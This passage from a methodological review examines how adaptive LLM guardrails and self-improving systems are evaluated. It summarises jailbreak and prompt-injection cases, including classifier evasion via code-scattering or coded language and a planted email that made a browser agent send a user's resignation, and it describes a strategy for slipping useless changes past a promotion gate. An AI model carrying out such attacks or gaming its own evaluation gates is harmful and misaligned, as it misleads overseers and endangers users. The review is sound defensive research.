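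Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrail on three published attacks that did not come from Sangfor's traffic. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100. For such a set, the share of attacks caught is

$$R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1},$$

with $F_1$ between 0 and 1. The F1 of 92.4 on LogicBreak, which states requests in formal logic, means that version 6 missed 14% of the attacks. The best static guardrail missed 16%. On DeepInception, version 6 missed 6% and AdaptiveGuard only 2%. Version 6 had a clear lead on CC-BOS, which uses classical Chinese, missing 11% against AdaptiveGuard's 28%. On attacks from outside Sangfor, its advantage is much less consistent than the main table suggests.

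### Which choices favor whom

All 15 threats had caused failures in Sangfor's own guardrail, so its starting scores were bound to be low, which makes the gain from updating look large. Rival guardrails may have handled the same threats well from the start. On classical Chinese, for example, the static Qwen3Guard-8B scored 93.4 while Sangfor's version 0 scored 72.7. However, the paper describes the six selected threats as ones that current guardrails struggle with. If this was a reason for selecting them, the choice favors Sangfor. The other eight threats that the system closed have no published scores.

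The static guardrails had no training data on the new threats, which also favors Sangfor. The comparison helps a customer choose between an updated guardrail and a free fixed one, but it cannot show that Sangfor's update method is good. To test the method, the researchers could have fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on the same 4,000 samples. Their ablation suggests that simple fine-tuning would do well. Training on the full batch, without selecting difficult samples, gave F1 scores of 97.3 on gambling and 98.5 on role-play, against 98.6 and 98.4 with selection, so selection mainly saves training data.

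Some of the gap comes from different rules about what is harmful. One harmful example in the territory set is a question about whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing have switched to Korean chili paste, based on the premise that the city belongs to South Korea. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates. A guardrail built for other rules may classify the question as a harmless mistake, so its low score doesn't show that an attacker fooled it.

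The comparison helps AdaptiveGuard on some threats and hurts it on others. AdaptiveGuard learns only when its detector flags inputs as unfamiliar. On four threats the detector triggered but flagged only 20% to 60% of the batch, and Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard the whole batch. On false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice the detector did not trigger, so AdaptiveGuard received no data, while Sangfor's system could rely on staff to confirm the threat.

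Version 6 leads AdaptiveGuard by an average of 22 points over the six threats, but by only 5.6 points on the four where AdaptiveGuard received data. The two threats where it received none account for 83% of the total gap. They reveal a real weakness that AdaptiveGuard's own evaluation could not show, because it left out jailbreaks that the detector had missed. However, the 22-point average compares an automatic detector with a service that has human help, while the 5.6-point average is closer to a comparison of update methods. Giving AdaptiveGuard the confirmed data for all six threats would have separated the effect of human help from that of the update method.

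### Persona Guardrail

Before drawing a test set, Ming and colleagues set aside the examples that start a round, but they don't describe keeping related prompts together. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules for a defense that Uber runs around its customer-facing AI agents.

Each agent has a list of the kinds of requests it should accept, and a general-purpose language model compares requests and answers with that list. Updates change the wording of the list, not the model's weights. Before working on an update, the team divides the examples into a discovery pool and held-out validation pools. It doesn't split related conversations, near-duplicates or variants from the same attack campaign between pools. It also limits how many examples can come from one source, so that a single attacker cannot dominate the sample.

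A separate program groups the errors in the discovery pool and proposes a new draft of the policy. It cannot change labels, approve its own draft or alter the active policy. The draft must meet preset thresholds on three held-out pools: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult cases, and samples of live traffic. After human review, the draft runs in shadow mode, where it judges live traffic without affecting users. The team then enforces it on a limited scale before full release, and can restore the old policy if something goes wrong.

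Pal and colleagues report that in production the false-block rate stays under 1% and the false-allow rate under 2%. They don't say how many labeled requests these rates are based on, and they don't give figures from before and after an update. The rates also depend on the traffic. The deployed model let through 15% of a general set of attacks in the tests used to choose it, so the 2% probably reflects a milder mix of requests. The system also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit. If most of those prompts are legitimate and users experience the rejection as a block, the false-block rate must exclude them, because they alone would push it above 1%.

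The best published evidence on the updates comes from a benchmark that the team divided into three parts of roughly 667 messages each. The first version of the allowed list had an accuracy of 91.9% on part one, the second 96.1% on part two, and the third 96.7% on part three. No version was built using the part it was tested on, but each was tested on different messages. The last gain of 0.6 points amounts to about four messages and could easily come from part three being slightly easier. Testing the second version on part three as well would have shown whether it did.

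The team also had other language models attack the guardrail over several turns. Even when the attackers had the exact list of allowed requests, the guardrail blocked more than 85% of the strongest attacker's attacks. However, the attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of the first-turn attacks, so an attacker that doesn't refuse might succeed more often.

### Repairs after bounties and incidents

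AI developers have also described updates to their own safeguards, usually with less detail about the process. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guardrail classifiers trained on synthetic examples based on written rules. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty for the first generation found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions. Further testing showed that attackers could also evade the classifiers by scattering a harmful request through a block of computer code or having the model answer in coded language. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the response, a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, and a later version that needs less computation.

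The next table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
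| Reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, to save computation | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rate falls at each step, but the counts are small. If the final system were no more robust than the two-stage one, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. At the previous generation's rate, the chance of this would be about 12%. The test conditions also changed. The classifiers protected three different Claude models, and before the last two tests Anthropic raised the top reward and replaced half of the questions. The reduction in computation is more certain. The final system needs about an eighth as much as the two-stage system.

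Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original classifiers. Their own implementation of the previous generation had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the redesign. The refusal rates in the table come from each system's first week in production, so they reflect different weeks of traffic.

In mid-2026, Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic (2026) trained a new classifier to target the reported behavior. The classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Like the replay results discussed earlier, this figure covers only a known attack.

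Anthropic also says it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin can stop more attacks without making the classifier any better at distinguishing attacks from legitimate work. A fair comparison therefore requires setting both versions to the same over-refusal rate first. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their first two systems, adjusting each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats before testing.

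OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update to an AI agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained an automated attacker that could try an attack in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack. In one successful attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, strengthened other safeguards at the same time and released the new version to all users. The account doesn't give attack success rates before and after the update. Because every user received the update, there was also no control group using the old version over the same period.

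### Attacks that nobody detects

Sangfor's figure of 14 out of 15 covers only threats that someone noticed, so it leaves out any attack that fools the guardrail and prompts no complaint. The search for unusual conversations helps, but it needs a cluster of 30, so a careful attacker who sends ten requests may never trigger it. A defense that gets worse at detecting its failures could appear to improve, because it would log fewer of them.

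Bug bounties can also miss jailbreaks that others find. No one in the bounty program for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers found a jailbreak that answered every question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. Government testers helping Anthropic also built a system that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

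The direct way to estimate undetected attacks is to check a random sample of the requests that the defense allowed. If staff check 3,000 and find no attacks, attacks could still make up as much as about 0.1% of allowed requests, with 95% confidence. That would be 1,000 missed attacks a day in a service that allows a million requests a day. Pal and colleagues use a more efficient approach, in which a stronger model judges the traffic without seeing the guardrail's decisions. People then review the cases where the two disagree, along with a sample of the cases where they agree, because both models may miss the same attack. To estimate the overall rate, the team has to weight each reviewed case according to how likely it was to be selected.

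Outsiders can check only part of this work. Sangfor has released its nine test sets and Uber has released its benchmark, but the live traffic is private, and Uber also withholds its exact production prompt.

### Running two versions on the same traffic

A company can remove much of this uncertainty by running the old and new versions side by side. Both judge every request, but only one decides what the user sees. Changes in traffic then affect both versions equally, unlike when each is measured in a different week.

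Let $b$ be the number of attacks that only the new version blocks, and $c$ the number that only the old version blocks. The new version then lets through

$$b-c$$

fewer attacks. Attacks that both versions miss cancel out, so staff can measure the difference without finding them. They have to label only the requests on which the versions disagree.

Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 600 out of a million requests. The new version alone blocks 240 attacks and 200 legitimate requests, and the old version alone blocks 40 attacks and 120 legitimate requests. The update therefore blocks 200 more attacks and 80 more legitimate requests. Pal and colleagues do not treat disagreements as errors because the number of disagreements alone would not show whether the update was an improvement.

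Sangfor could have kept a frozen copy of version 0 running silently through all six rounds to measure how many real attacks the updates stopped in total. This is easy for a small classifier that reads requests but harder for one that reads answers, because a blocked request produces no answer to judge. For an agent that takes actions, the frozen copy would have to work in a simulation.

Attackers can bias the comparison because they respond only to the version in force. Before release, they have adapted to the old version, so the new one looks better than it is. If the company puts the new version in force and keeps testing the old one alongside it, attackers start adapting to the new version and the bias gradually shifts toward the old one. A new version that wins in both periods has passed a much harder test than one that wins only before release.

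Randomly assigning customers to the two versions would also show how attackers and ordinary users respond to each. Each customer should stay with one version, and accounts that appear to belong to the same attack campaign should get the same one. Even so, an attacker with several unlinked accounts could find the weaker version and direct all attacks at it. The method also leaves some customers with the older defense, which is hard to justify when a single successful attack could cause serious harm.

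## Audits of unequal tuning budgets

Sangfor gave its own guardrail new training data for every threat but gave the static guardrails none. Researchers in automated machine learning (AutoML) have dealt with this kind of gap for longer, and their work helps show how much it can distort a result. The user gives AutoML software a table of data and picks a column to predict, such as which customers will cancel a subscription. The software tries many algorithms with many settings, scores each combination, and returns the best one or a blend of several.

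Most machine learning algorithms stop when they finish training, but an AutoML framework usually keeps searching until its time runs out. Its score means little without the time limit, so AutoML researchers had to think about budgets early. The scores of defenses that learn from deployment data also depend on how much data, computation and staff time went into the updates.

### How the AutoML Benchmark controls a comparison

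The AutoML Benchmark is the field's standard test. *An Open Source AutoML Benchmark* (Gijsbers, LeDell et al., 2019) introduced it with four frameworks and 39 datasets, and *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno et al., 2022) expanded it to nine frameworks and 104 datasets.

The benchmark splits each dataset into ten folds. A framework searches and trains on nine of them, and the benchmark scores the resulting model on the tenth, repeating this until each fold has been the test once. All frameworks get the same folds. Each search is limited to one or four hours and runs on the same type of rented machine, with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. The frameworks' developers helped connect their own software to the benchmark and chose the mode it runs in, which makes it less likely that a framework performs badly because it was set up wrongly.

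If a framework crashes or returns nothing, the benchmark gives it the score of a constant predictor, which makes the same prediction for every input. This penalty is harsh, but crashes are more common on difficult datasets, so leaving them out would favor unreliable frameworks. Testers of safety defenses need a similar rule for timeouts and failed judge calls.

Gijsbers and colleagues designed these controls after finding unfair comparisons in earlier work. Balaji and Allen (2018) ran one framework with the wrong optimization target and another with its search for settings switched off. Ferreira and colleagues (2021) gave one framework six hours and another one hour, and limited a third by the number of search rounds instead of time. Truong and colleagues (2019) chose a 15-minute limit at which most tools returned a result on at least 70% of the datasets, so a tool could look better because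 it had failed on the hard ones.

Some tuning happens before the measured budget begins. The framework auto-sklearn 2 starts its search with models that its developers selected using hundreds of public datasets, probably including some in the benchmark. The benchmark's team could not remove this advantage, so they left the framework out of the rankings. A guardrail classifier that trained on thousands of jailbreaks before release has a similar advantage, and giving every defense an equal budget after release does not remove it.

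The benchmark also cannot show why one framework beats another, because it compares whole frameworks that differ in their algorithms, search methods and ways of blending models all at once.

### A lead that mostly disappeared

Testing one framework with these controls takes about 40,000 processor hours, so developers often run shorter and looser comparisons of their own. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited one such comparison involving their own system, Orcetra. Orcetra is a simple 1,661-line program that tries standard models and then searches semi-randomly for better settings.

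With a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, two established frameworks. The lead over FLAML had a p-value of about $10^{-45}$, but a significance test cannot detect an unfair advantage that is present on every dataset.

Orcetra had two such advantages. Its search scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, while the rivals chose their models using training data and used the test data only once. Orcetra also checked the time only between candidates, so a model that started training at 59 seconds could run to completion. Its median run time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The overruns were worse because four datasets ran at once on a machine with 20 processor cores, and every model requested all 20. Under this load, the rivals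 tried fewer models, while Orcetra took longer.

For the corrected run, Zhang and Zhao set aside part of the training data for choosing the model, enforced the deadline from outside the program, and gave each framework an equal share of the processor cores. They ran it on a random sample of the datasets.

| Run | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all 513 datasets | 57.1% | 21.6% | 10.9% | 10.3% |
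| Original, 143 sampled datasets | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Corrected, same 143 datasets | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |

In the corrected run, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result against AutoGluon was similar, at 68 to 62.

To separate the two causes, the researchers scored the same searches under both selection rules on 104 datasets. Choosing the model on test data gave Orcetra a win rate of 37.5%, and choosing it on validation data gave 32.7%. The selection rule therefore accounted for 4.8 points, or five datasets. Accuracy was the same under both rules on two-thirds of the classification datasets, mostly because both picked the same model. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also found a small effect. In 20 of 24 combinations of model type and benchmark, the average gain from tuning on test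 data was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal compute. This is plausible, but they reached it by elimination. The corrected run changed both the deadline and the division of processor cores, and no run changed only one. An earlier 30-second test also complicates the explanation, because Orcetra won on 78.4% of datasets even though it and FLAML used almost the same median time. A selection effect of about five points seems too small to explain such a lead. Orcetra ran long on some of those datasets, but the paper does not show whether that accounts for the rest of the lead.

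The audit also found that combining result files from different runs could inflate Orcetra's win rate. The team had repeated the 131 regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number, to test a new feature. Orcetra's wins on these tasks rose from 70 to 91, although the feature was never part of a winning model and Orcetra's score was unchanged on 117 of the tasks. The machine had been busier during the repeat, which hurt the two rivals that kept closer to their time limits. Merging the new files with the old ones would have raised Orcetra's overall win rate to 61.2%. A team could make the same error by comparing new results for its updated defense with a rival's saved scores, since the models, judges and servers behind those scores may have changed.

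### Repeated attempts as a rival

A method can also win simply because it makes more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AI agents. An agent's harness is the code and text around its language model, including its prompts, tools and memory. In harness evolution, a model reads records of the agent's past attempts and rewrites the harness, and then the agent tries again. HARD, the defense by Ruan and colleagues, applies much the same idea to safety by rewriting an agent's security policy and tool checks.

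Earlier studies of harness evolution had not compared it with simply running the original agent several times. Wang and colleagues gave four methods a budget of five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness and picks one.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness, but each attempt builds on the one before.
- Harness evolution rewrites one harness that all tasks share.
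- Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task.

The agents worked on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In one experiment they had no outside feedback, so in parallel sampling the model had to choose its own best answer. In the other, they could use the benchmark's tests to check whether an attempt had worked. The table gives averages over three language models.

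| Method | Success without tests | Solved in at least one of five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution did not beat plain repeated sampling in either experiment. Without tests, it did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. With tests, it scored 11 points higher than a single attempt, so it would look successful if that were the only baseline.

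The budget counted only attempts at the task. Harness evolution also used model calls to analyze failures and rewrite the harness, so it probably used more computation than parallel sampling, yet it performed worse.

A further experiment tested whether an evolved harness helps on new tasks. The researchers evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. Average success on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Each task is worth about 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a small gain, but it rules out one as large as the table's 11 points.

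Rewriting the harness did help in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, harness scaling scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, against 43.3 for sequential refinement. Both methods were limited to 2,000 game actions, but this limit does not count the computation spent on rewriting. On the simulation games of EdgeBench, where both methods had 12 hours, the gain with the same model was smaller, with scores of 54.7 for harness scaling and 48.3 for sequential refinement. Each harness was adapted to a single game, so the results do not show that a rewritten harness helps in other games. A defense that learns from past attacks has to apply what it learned to new requests, so the test on 34 new tasks is more relevant.

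Safety studies could use a similar control. If a learning defense makes five model calls per request, the study should compare it with a static guardrail that also makes five calls and takes a majority vote. In EvoDefense, a second round of revision on the same request roughly halved the success rate of one attack without any lasting learning, so extra computation alone can improve a defense.

### What a cap on model calls counts

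In one case, involving prompt optimization, researchers set an explicit cap on the tuning budget. A prompt optimizer uses one language model to rewrite the instructions for another, tests each version on sample questions and keeps the best. Defenses that update a written policy or a safety prompt work in much the same way.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, compared their optimizer, BudgetAPO, with five others, allowing each 250 calls to the model whose prompt it was improving. BudgetAPO uses its first 16 calls to measure how much scores vary from question to question, then tests each candidate prompt on more questions when they vary more. It compares all candidates on the same questions.

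BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% across five models and seven benchmarks. The best rival averaged 61.5%, and GEPA, a well-known optimizer, averaged 59.9%. GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs, compared with 13% for BudgetAPO.

A test of one model at several budgets shows that the choice of 250 calls strongly affected this result. The third optimizer in the table, aPSF, rewrites prompts one component at a time.

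| Calls allowed | BudgetAPO | GEPA | aPSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.9% | 59.2% | 65.0% |
| 150 | 67.0% | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| 250 | 65.2% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| 350 | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| 500 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.0% |

BudgetAPO has an advantage at small budgets, but the three methods are practically tied at 500 calls. On another model, GEPA is slightly ahead at 1,000 calls, with 71.9% against 71.6%.

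GEPA's score jumps between 300 and 350 calls because it begins by scoring a prompt on its whole validation set, and Liu and colleagues gave it sets of 300 questions on five of the seven benchmarks. With a cap of 250 calls, GEPA used up its budget before it could choose a better prompt. A smaller validation set would presumably have left it some calls for the search. All the optimizers had the same cap, but this setup put GEPA at a disadvantage.

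The cap also excludes, for every method, calls to the model that writes the new prompts. This is acceptable when that model costs little to run. In a safety defense, however, the model that analyzes failures and writes rules may be the most expensive part, and a cap that excluded its calls would favor systems that rely on it heavily.

### A ledger for safety defenses

A budget given as a single number, such as 60 seconds, five attempts or 250 calls, always leaves out other resources. Researchers who compare safety defenses could instead publish a table with a row for each resource. The examples in the last column come from studies discussed so far.

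| Entry | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled attacks | Attacks used for learning before and after release, including generated variants | AdaptiveGuard trained on 17,176 jailbreak prompts before its test began |
| Judge calls | Model calls that label outcomes, write updates or score candidates | BudgetAPO's cap omits the model that writes prompts |
| Training compute | Processor time for every training run, including failed ones | Sangfor's guardrail trains again from its base model in each round |
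| Human hours | Time spent finding attacks, checking labels, fixing updates and setting up rivals | Ming and colleagues report about two staff hours to prepare each round |
| Candidates tried | Every version that anyone scored, including informal trials | Orcetra's developers did not log this number in the original runs |
| Added cost per request | Extra time and model calls while the defense is running | Slater's learned rules take 11 to 15 milliseconds, and the GPT-4o check about a second |
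| Attacker queries | Tries allowed per harmful request, and the feedback after each | CAITLYN's attacker could reword each blocked input five times |

The entry for judge calls should include the calls used to produce labels that a defense gets from elsewhere. If a rival trains on attacks that a learning defense collected and labeled, both have benefited from that work, so those calls should appear in the ledger under both defenses.

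The number of attacker queries measures how hard the test was. Testers should give the attacker the same query limit against every defense and report how much of it successful attacks used. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) does this for the defense RETA. Successful attacks on one model took a median of 19 search steps against RETA and 11 against a rival. A step means something different for each type of attack, so the medians would be easier to interpret as queries to the defended system. They also exclude attacks that never succeeded, so the attack success rate must be reported with them.

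Some of these costs arise once, some with every update and some with every request. For an operator that makes $u$ updates and handles $N$ requests, the total is

$$C = C_{\text{start}} + uC_{\text{update}} + Nc,$$

where $C_{\text{start}}$ is the cost of building the defense, $C_{\text{update}}$ the average cost of an update and $c$ the added cost per request. Take invented prices of \$2,000 for an update and a tenth of a cent per request. A service with a million requests a day would spend \$1,000 a day on the per-request cost, and after two days this would exceed the cost of the update. A defense that learns cheaply but calls a second model on every request can therefore be the more expensive choice.

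### Three rules for matching budgets

The ledger records what each defense used but does not define a fair match. Let $A_m(b)$ be the attack success rate of method $m$ after tuning with budget $b$, with every method set to the same over-refusal rate. Researchers can compare two methods at the same $b$, compare the lowest attack success rate each can reach, or plot $A_m(b)$ over a range of budgets.

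Matching resources suits an operator with a fixed budget, but the result depends on which resource the tester holds equal. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, which compares two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. They tried 23 settings each for the newer optimizer, Muon, and the standard one, AdamW. On two small language models, Muon had 3% to 4% lower average loss (a measure of error) when both had processed the same amount of data. Muon's steps took much longer in the version they tested, and at equal training time AdamW was ahead by 3% to 7%. On two image models, Muon did better in both comparisons.

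The number of settings tried mattered too. With one randomly chosen setting, Muon's expected loss was 13.7% above the best in its pool, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings, both gaps were below 1%. A quick trial would therefore have underrated Muon. A safety defense with many thresholds and prompts may likewise do badly on default settings but well after a week of tuning.

Tuning each method as well as possible suits a different claim, that one method is better in principle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training by trial and error, describes a fair protocol as one that gives every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, though not necessarily identical settings. Tuning rivals properly can shrink a reported lead considerably. Developers of new optimizers had claimed that theirs trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic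 Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tuned each optimizer carefully and found that even the fastest was only 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models and 1.1 times as fast on a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

This rule is hard to apply because it is difficult to know when a method has reached its best. Researchers tend to keep working on their own system after they have stopped working on the rival. A shared stopping rule would help, such as ending the search after 20 candidates in a row bring no improvement on the validation split. The rival's developers could also tune it themselves, much as the AutoML Benchmark lets developers choose the mode for their own framework.

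Plotting performance over a range of budgets gives the most information because it shows where one method overtakes another. For safety defenses, *Rapid Response* has the closest thing to such a plot. It tested its update methods with different amounts of generated data, and the curves for the fine-tuned classifier and the appended reminder cross.

The number of budgets a curve needs depends on the field. Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers (2025), in *AutoML Benchmark with shorter time constraints and early stopping*, found that the ranking of AutoML frameworks changed little between time limits of five minutes and one hour, although one framework dropped by about 1.6 places in average rank when the limit fell to ten minutes. Rankings were less stable in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning. On tasks such as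 controlling simulated robots, scores leveled off before the ranking of the algorithms settled, so a team that stops tuning when its scores level off may pick the wrong winner. The study recommends 25 to 50 trials per algorithm as a compromise.

Three tuning budgets would be a reasonable minimum for most safety studies. One should be what a small operator could afford, and the largest should be high enough that no method is still improving quickly.

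### Retraining the static rival

The most useful control for a learning defense is an ordinary static classifier that the tester trains once on the attacks the defense has collected and never updates. If this classifier does as well as the learning defense, the gain came from the new data rather than from how the defense uses it.

Research on continual learning, in which models keep training as new data arrives, suggests that simply training on a mixture of new and stored examples is a hard control to beat. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) compared this control with specialized methods. Given equal computation, the control beat every specialized method tested, at several budgets.

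An example with invented numbers shows how the control can change a ranking. An operator runs a learning defense for two months. The system collects 300 successful attacks each month, and staff confirm the labels. A tester trains a static classifier on the first 300 and then leaves it unchanged. A second copy retrains at the end of each month on everything collected so far, which makes it a simple learning defense. Each team may try ten candidates per update.

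The tester freezes all four systems at the end of each month and tests them on 1,000 attacks from the following month. Each system's threshold is set to block 1% of the same legitimate requests.

| Defense (all figures invented) | Labeled attacks used by the second test | Added time per request | Attack success, first test | Attack success, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static classifier, as released | 0 | 20 ms | 40% | 43% |
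| Learning defense | 600 | 400 ms | 20% | 17% |
| Static classifier, retrained once | 300 | 20 ms | 16% | 25% |
| Same classifier, retrained monthly | 600 | 20 ms | 16% | 13% |

When the static classifier gets the same 300 attacks as the learning defense, it leads by 4 points and adds much less delay to each request. If the first test had included only the top two rows, it would have shown the learning defense halving attack success. With 1,000 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the static classifier's lead runs from roughly 0.6 to 7.4 points. That interval is too narrow for a general claim about the two update methods, because all the training data comes from one month of traffic.

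In the second test, the learning defense does 8 points better than the classifier that stopped learning. Continued updates help because attackers have changed their methods. But the classifier retrained monthly does better still, so the operator should keep collecting attacks and replace the learning defense with ordinary retraining.

Published safety studies include only parts of this comparison. Yang and colleagues retrained a rival classifier on the same new prompts. Le and colleagues tested simple recall of past attacks but did not retrain any of the static rivals.

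The control classifier learned from failures that another system found, an advantage it would lack in practice. Testers should therefore also run the design described earlier, in which each defense collects its own failures. If the classifier does well with the shared log but badly with the failures it collects itself, the learning defense's main strength is finding attacks.

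## Repeated selection and the reporting of rejected candidates

In the invented comparison of retrained classifiers, each team could try ten candidates per update. Equal numbers of attempts make a comparison fairer, but the winning scores still tend to be too high, because a candidate that scores best among many has usually done so partly by chance.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose $K$ candidates are equally good, and each measured score differs from the true value by a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a candidate picked in advance, the average error is zero. The candidate with the best score usually has an error in its favor, and the average size of that error is at most

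$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

The bound grows slowly, from 2.1$\sigma$ with 10 candidates to 3.0$\sigma$ with 100, but it matters on test sets of ordinary size. If 20 candidates each let through 20% of attacks and are tested on 500 attacks, each measured rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points, so the bound is 4.4 points. If the errors are independent, the actual bias averages 3.3 points, so the best candidate appears to let through only 16.7% on average.

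Most gates test all candidates on the same attacks, which makes their errors similar. If the 500 attacks happen to be easy to block, every candidate scores well, and this does not affect which one wins. Only errors that differ between candidates can produce a lucky winner. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 3.3 points to 1.1. At an attack success rate of 20%, that correlation means that two candidates differ on about 16 of the 500 attacks, which is plausible for small changes to one prompt. In the AutoML search that Zhang and Zhao audited, the bias reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the bound predicts. Testing every candidate on the same attacks does not reduce the risk that the whole test set is unrepresentative.

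A gate can make many false promotions even when the bias in the winner's score is small, because it checks only whether a candidate beats the current version. Suppose eight new candidates are exactly as good as the current version. Ignoring ties, each of the nine is equally likely to score highest, so the chance that at least one candidate beats the current version is 8 in 9. A gate that accepts any positive difference would make a false promotion in the first round 89% of the time, even if the apparent gain were tiny.

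### Three sources of false promotions

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and test them on a fixed benchmark. It traces false promotions to three sources: choosing the best candidate in a round, testing over many rounds, and designing later candidates from earlier results. The study did not test safety defenses, but the gate of a learning defense has the same statistical problem.

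If a gate passes 5% of useless candidates, a round with eight independent useless candidates has a 34% chance of passing at least one. Over 20 such rounds, at least one false promotion is almost certain. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For these 160 tests, each candidate has to reach a significance level of about 0.03%.

The correction can fail when a team designs new candidates from earlier scores. Suppose engineers try many small changes to a classifier, none of which has any real effect. They keep 16 that each seemed to help by about one standard error and combine them in one candidate. If the effects add up and the errors are independent, the combined candidate's apparent gain is 16 times that of a single change, but its standard error is only four times as large. It therefore scores about four standard errors above the current version.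 A candidate chosen in advance with no real effect would score that high in only about three of every 100,000 tests, so the combined candidate easily passes the corrected test despite having no real effect. The correction is valid only if the engineers choose the candidate without using the test results, and they used those results to build this one.

Hiding the scores makes this harder but does not prevent it. Sun and colleagues construct a strategy that uses only whether the gate promoted each candidate. It pairs each meaningless change with a tiny real improvement, so that promotions reveal which meaningless changes happen to score well on the test set. After enough promotions, it combines those changes into a candidate with no real improvement. For the class of gates in their proof, this strategy eventually succeeds unless the gate requires stronger evidence as promotions accumulate.

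### Revealing less about the test set

The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine learning competitions, limits what participants can learn from a leaderboard. As Sun and colleagues summarize it, the Ladder releases a score only when a submission improves significantly on earlier ones. Suppose the required margin is one point and the best published score is 80%. A team that scores 80.4% gets no new score, so it cannot tell whether its latest change slightly helped or hurt. The engineers with the 16 meaningless changes would get no new score for any change that appeared to gain less than the margin.

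Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, reveals only which candidate the gate promoted, if any. The part of the system that proposes changes can use separate development data freely, but it never sees scores or individual results from the evaluation set. REUSE also accounts for the information that leaks through the promotion decisions.

Before the run starts, the evaluator can account for repeated selection by counting every sequence of decisions the gate might make, such as "promote candidate 3, reject all, promote candidate 1". Each sequence determines which candidates the proposer would submit next, regardless of what the evaluation set contains, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for each of those candidates. If the gate is strict enough to cover all possible sequences together, it also covers the one that occurs.

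For tests with a pass or fail result, the gate uses a sign test, which counts only the items on which the candidate and the current version disagree. Let $M$ be the number of disagreements and $n_+$ the number that the candidate wins. A candidate that is no better than the current version has at most a 50% chance of winning each disagreement, so the p-value is the probability of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin.

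In round $t$, after $p$ earlier promotions, REUSE allows each comparison an error probability of

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\times(p+1)(p+2)\times K^{p+1}\times\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

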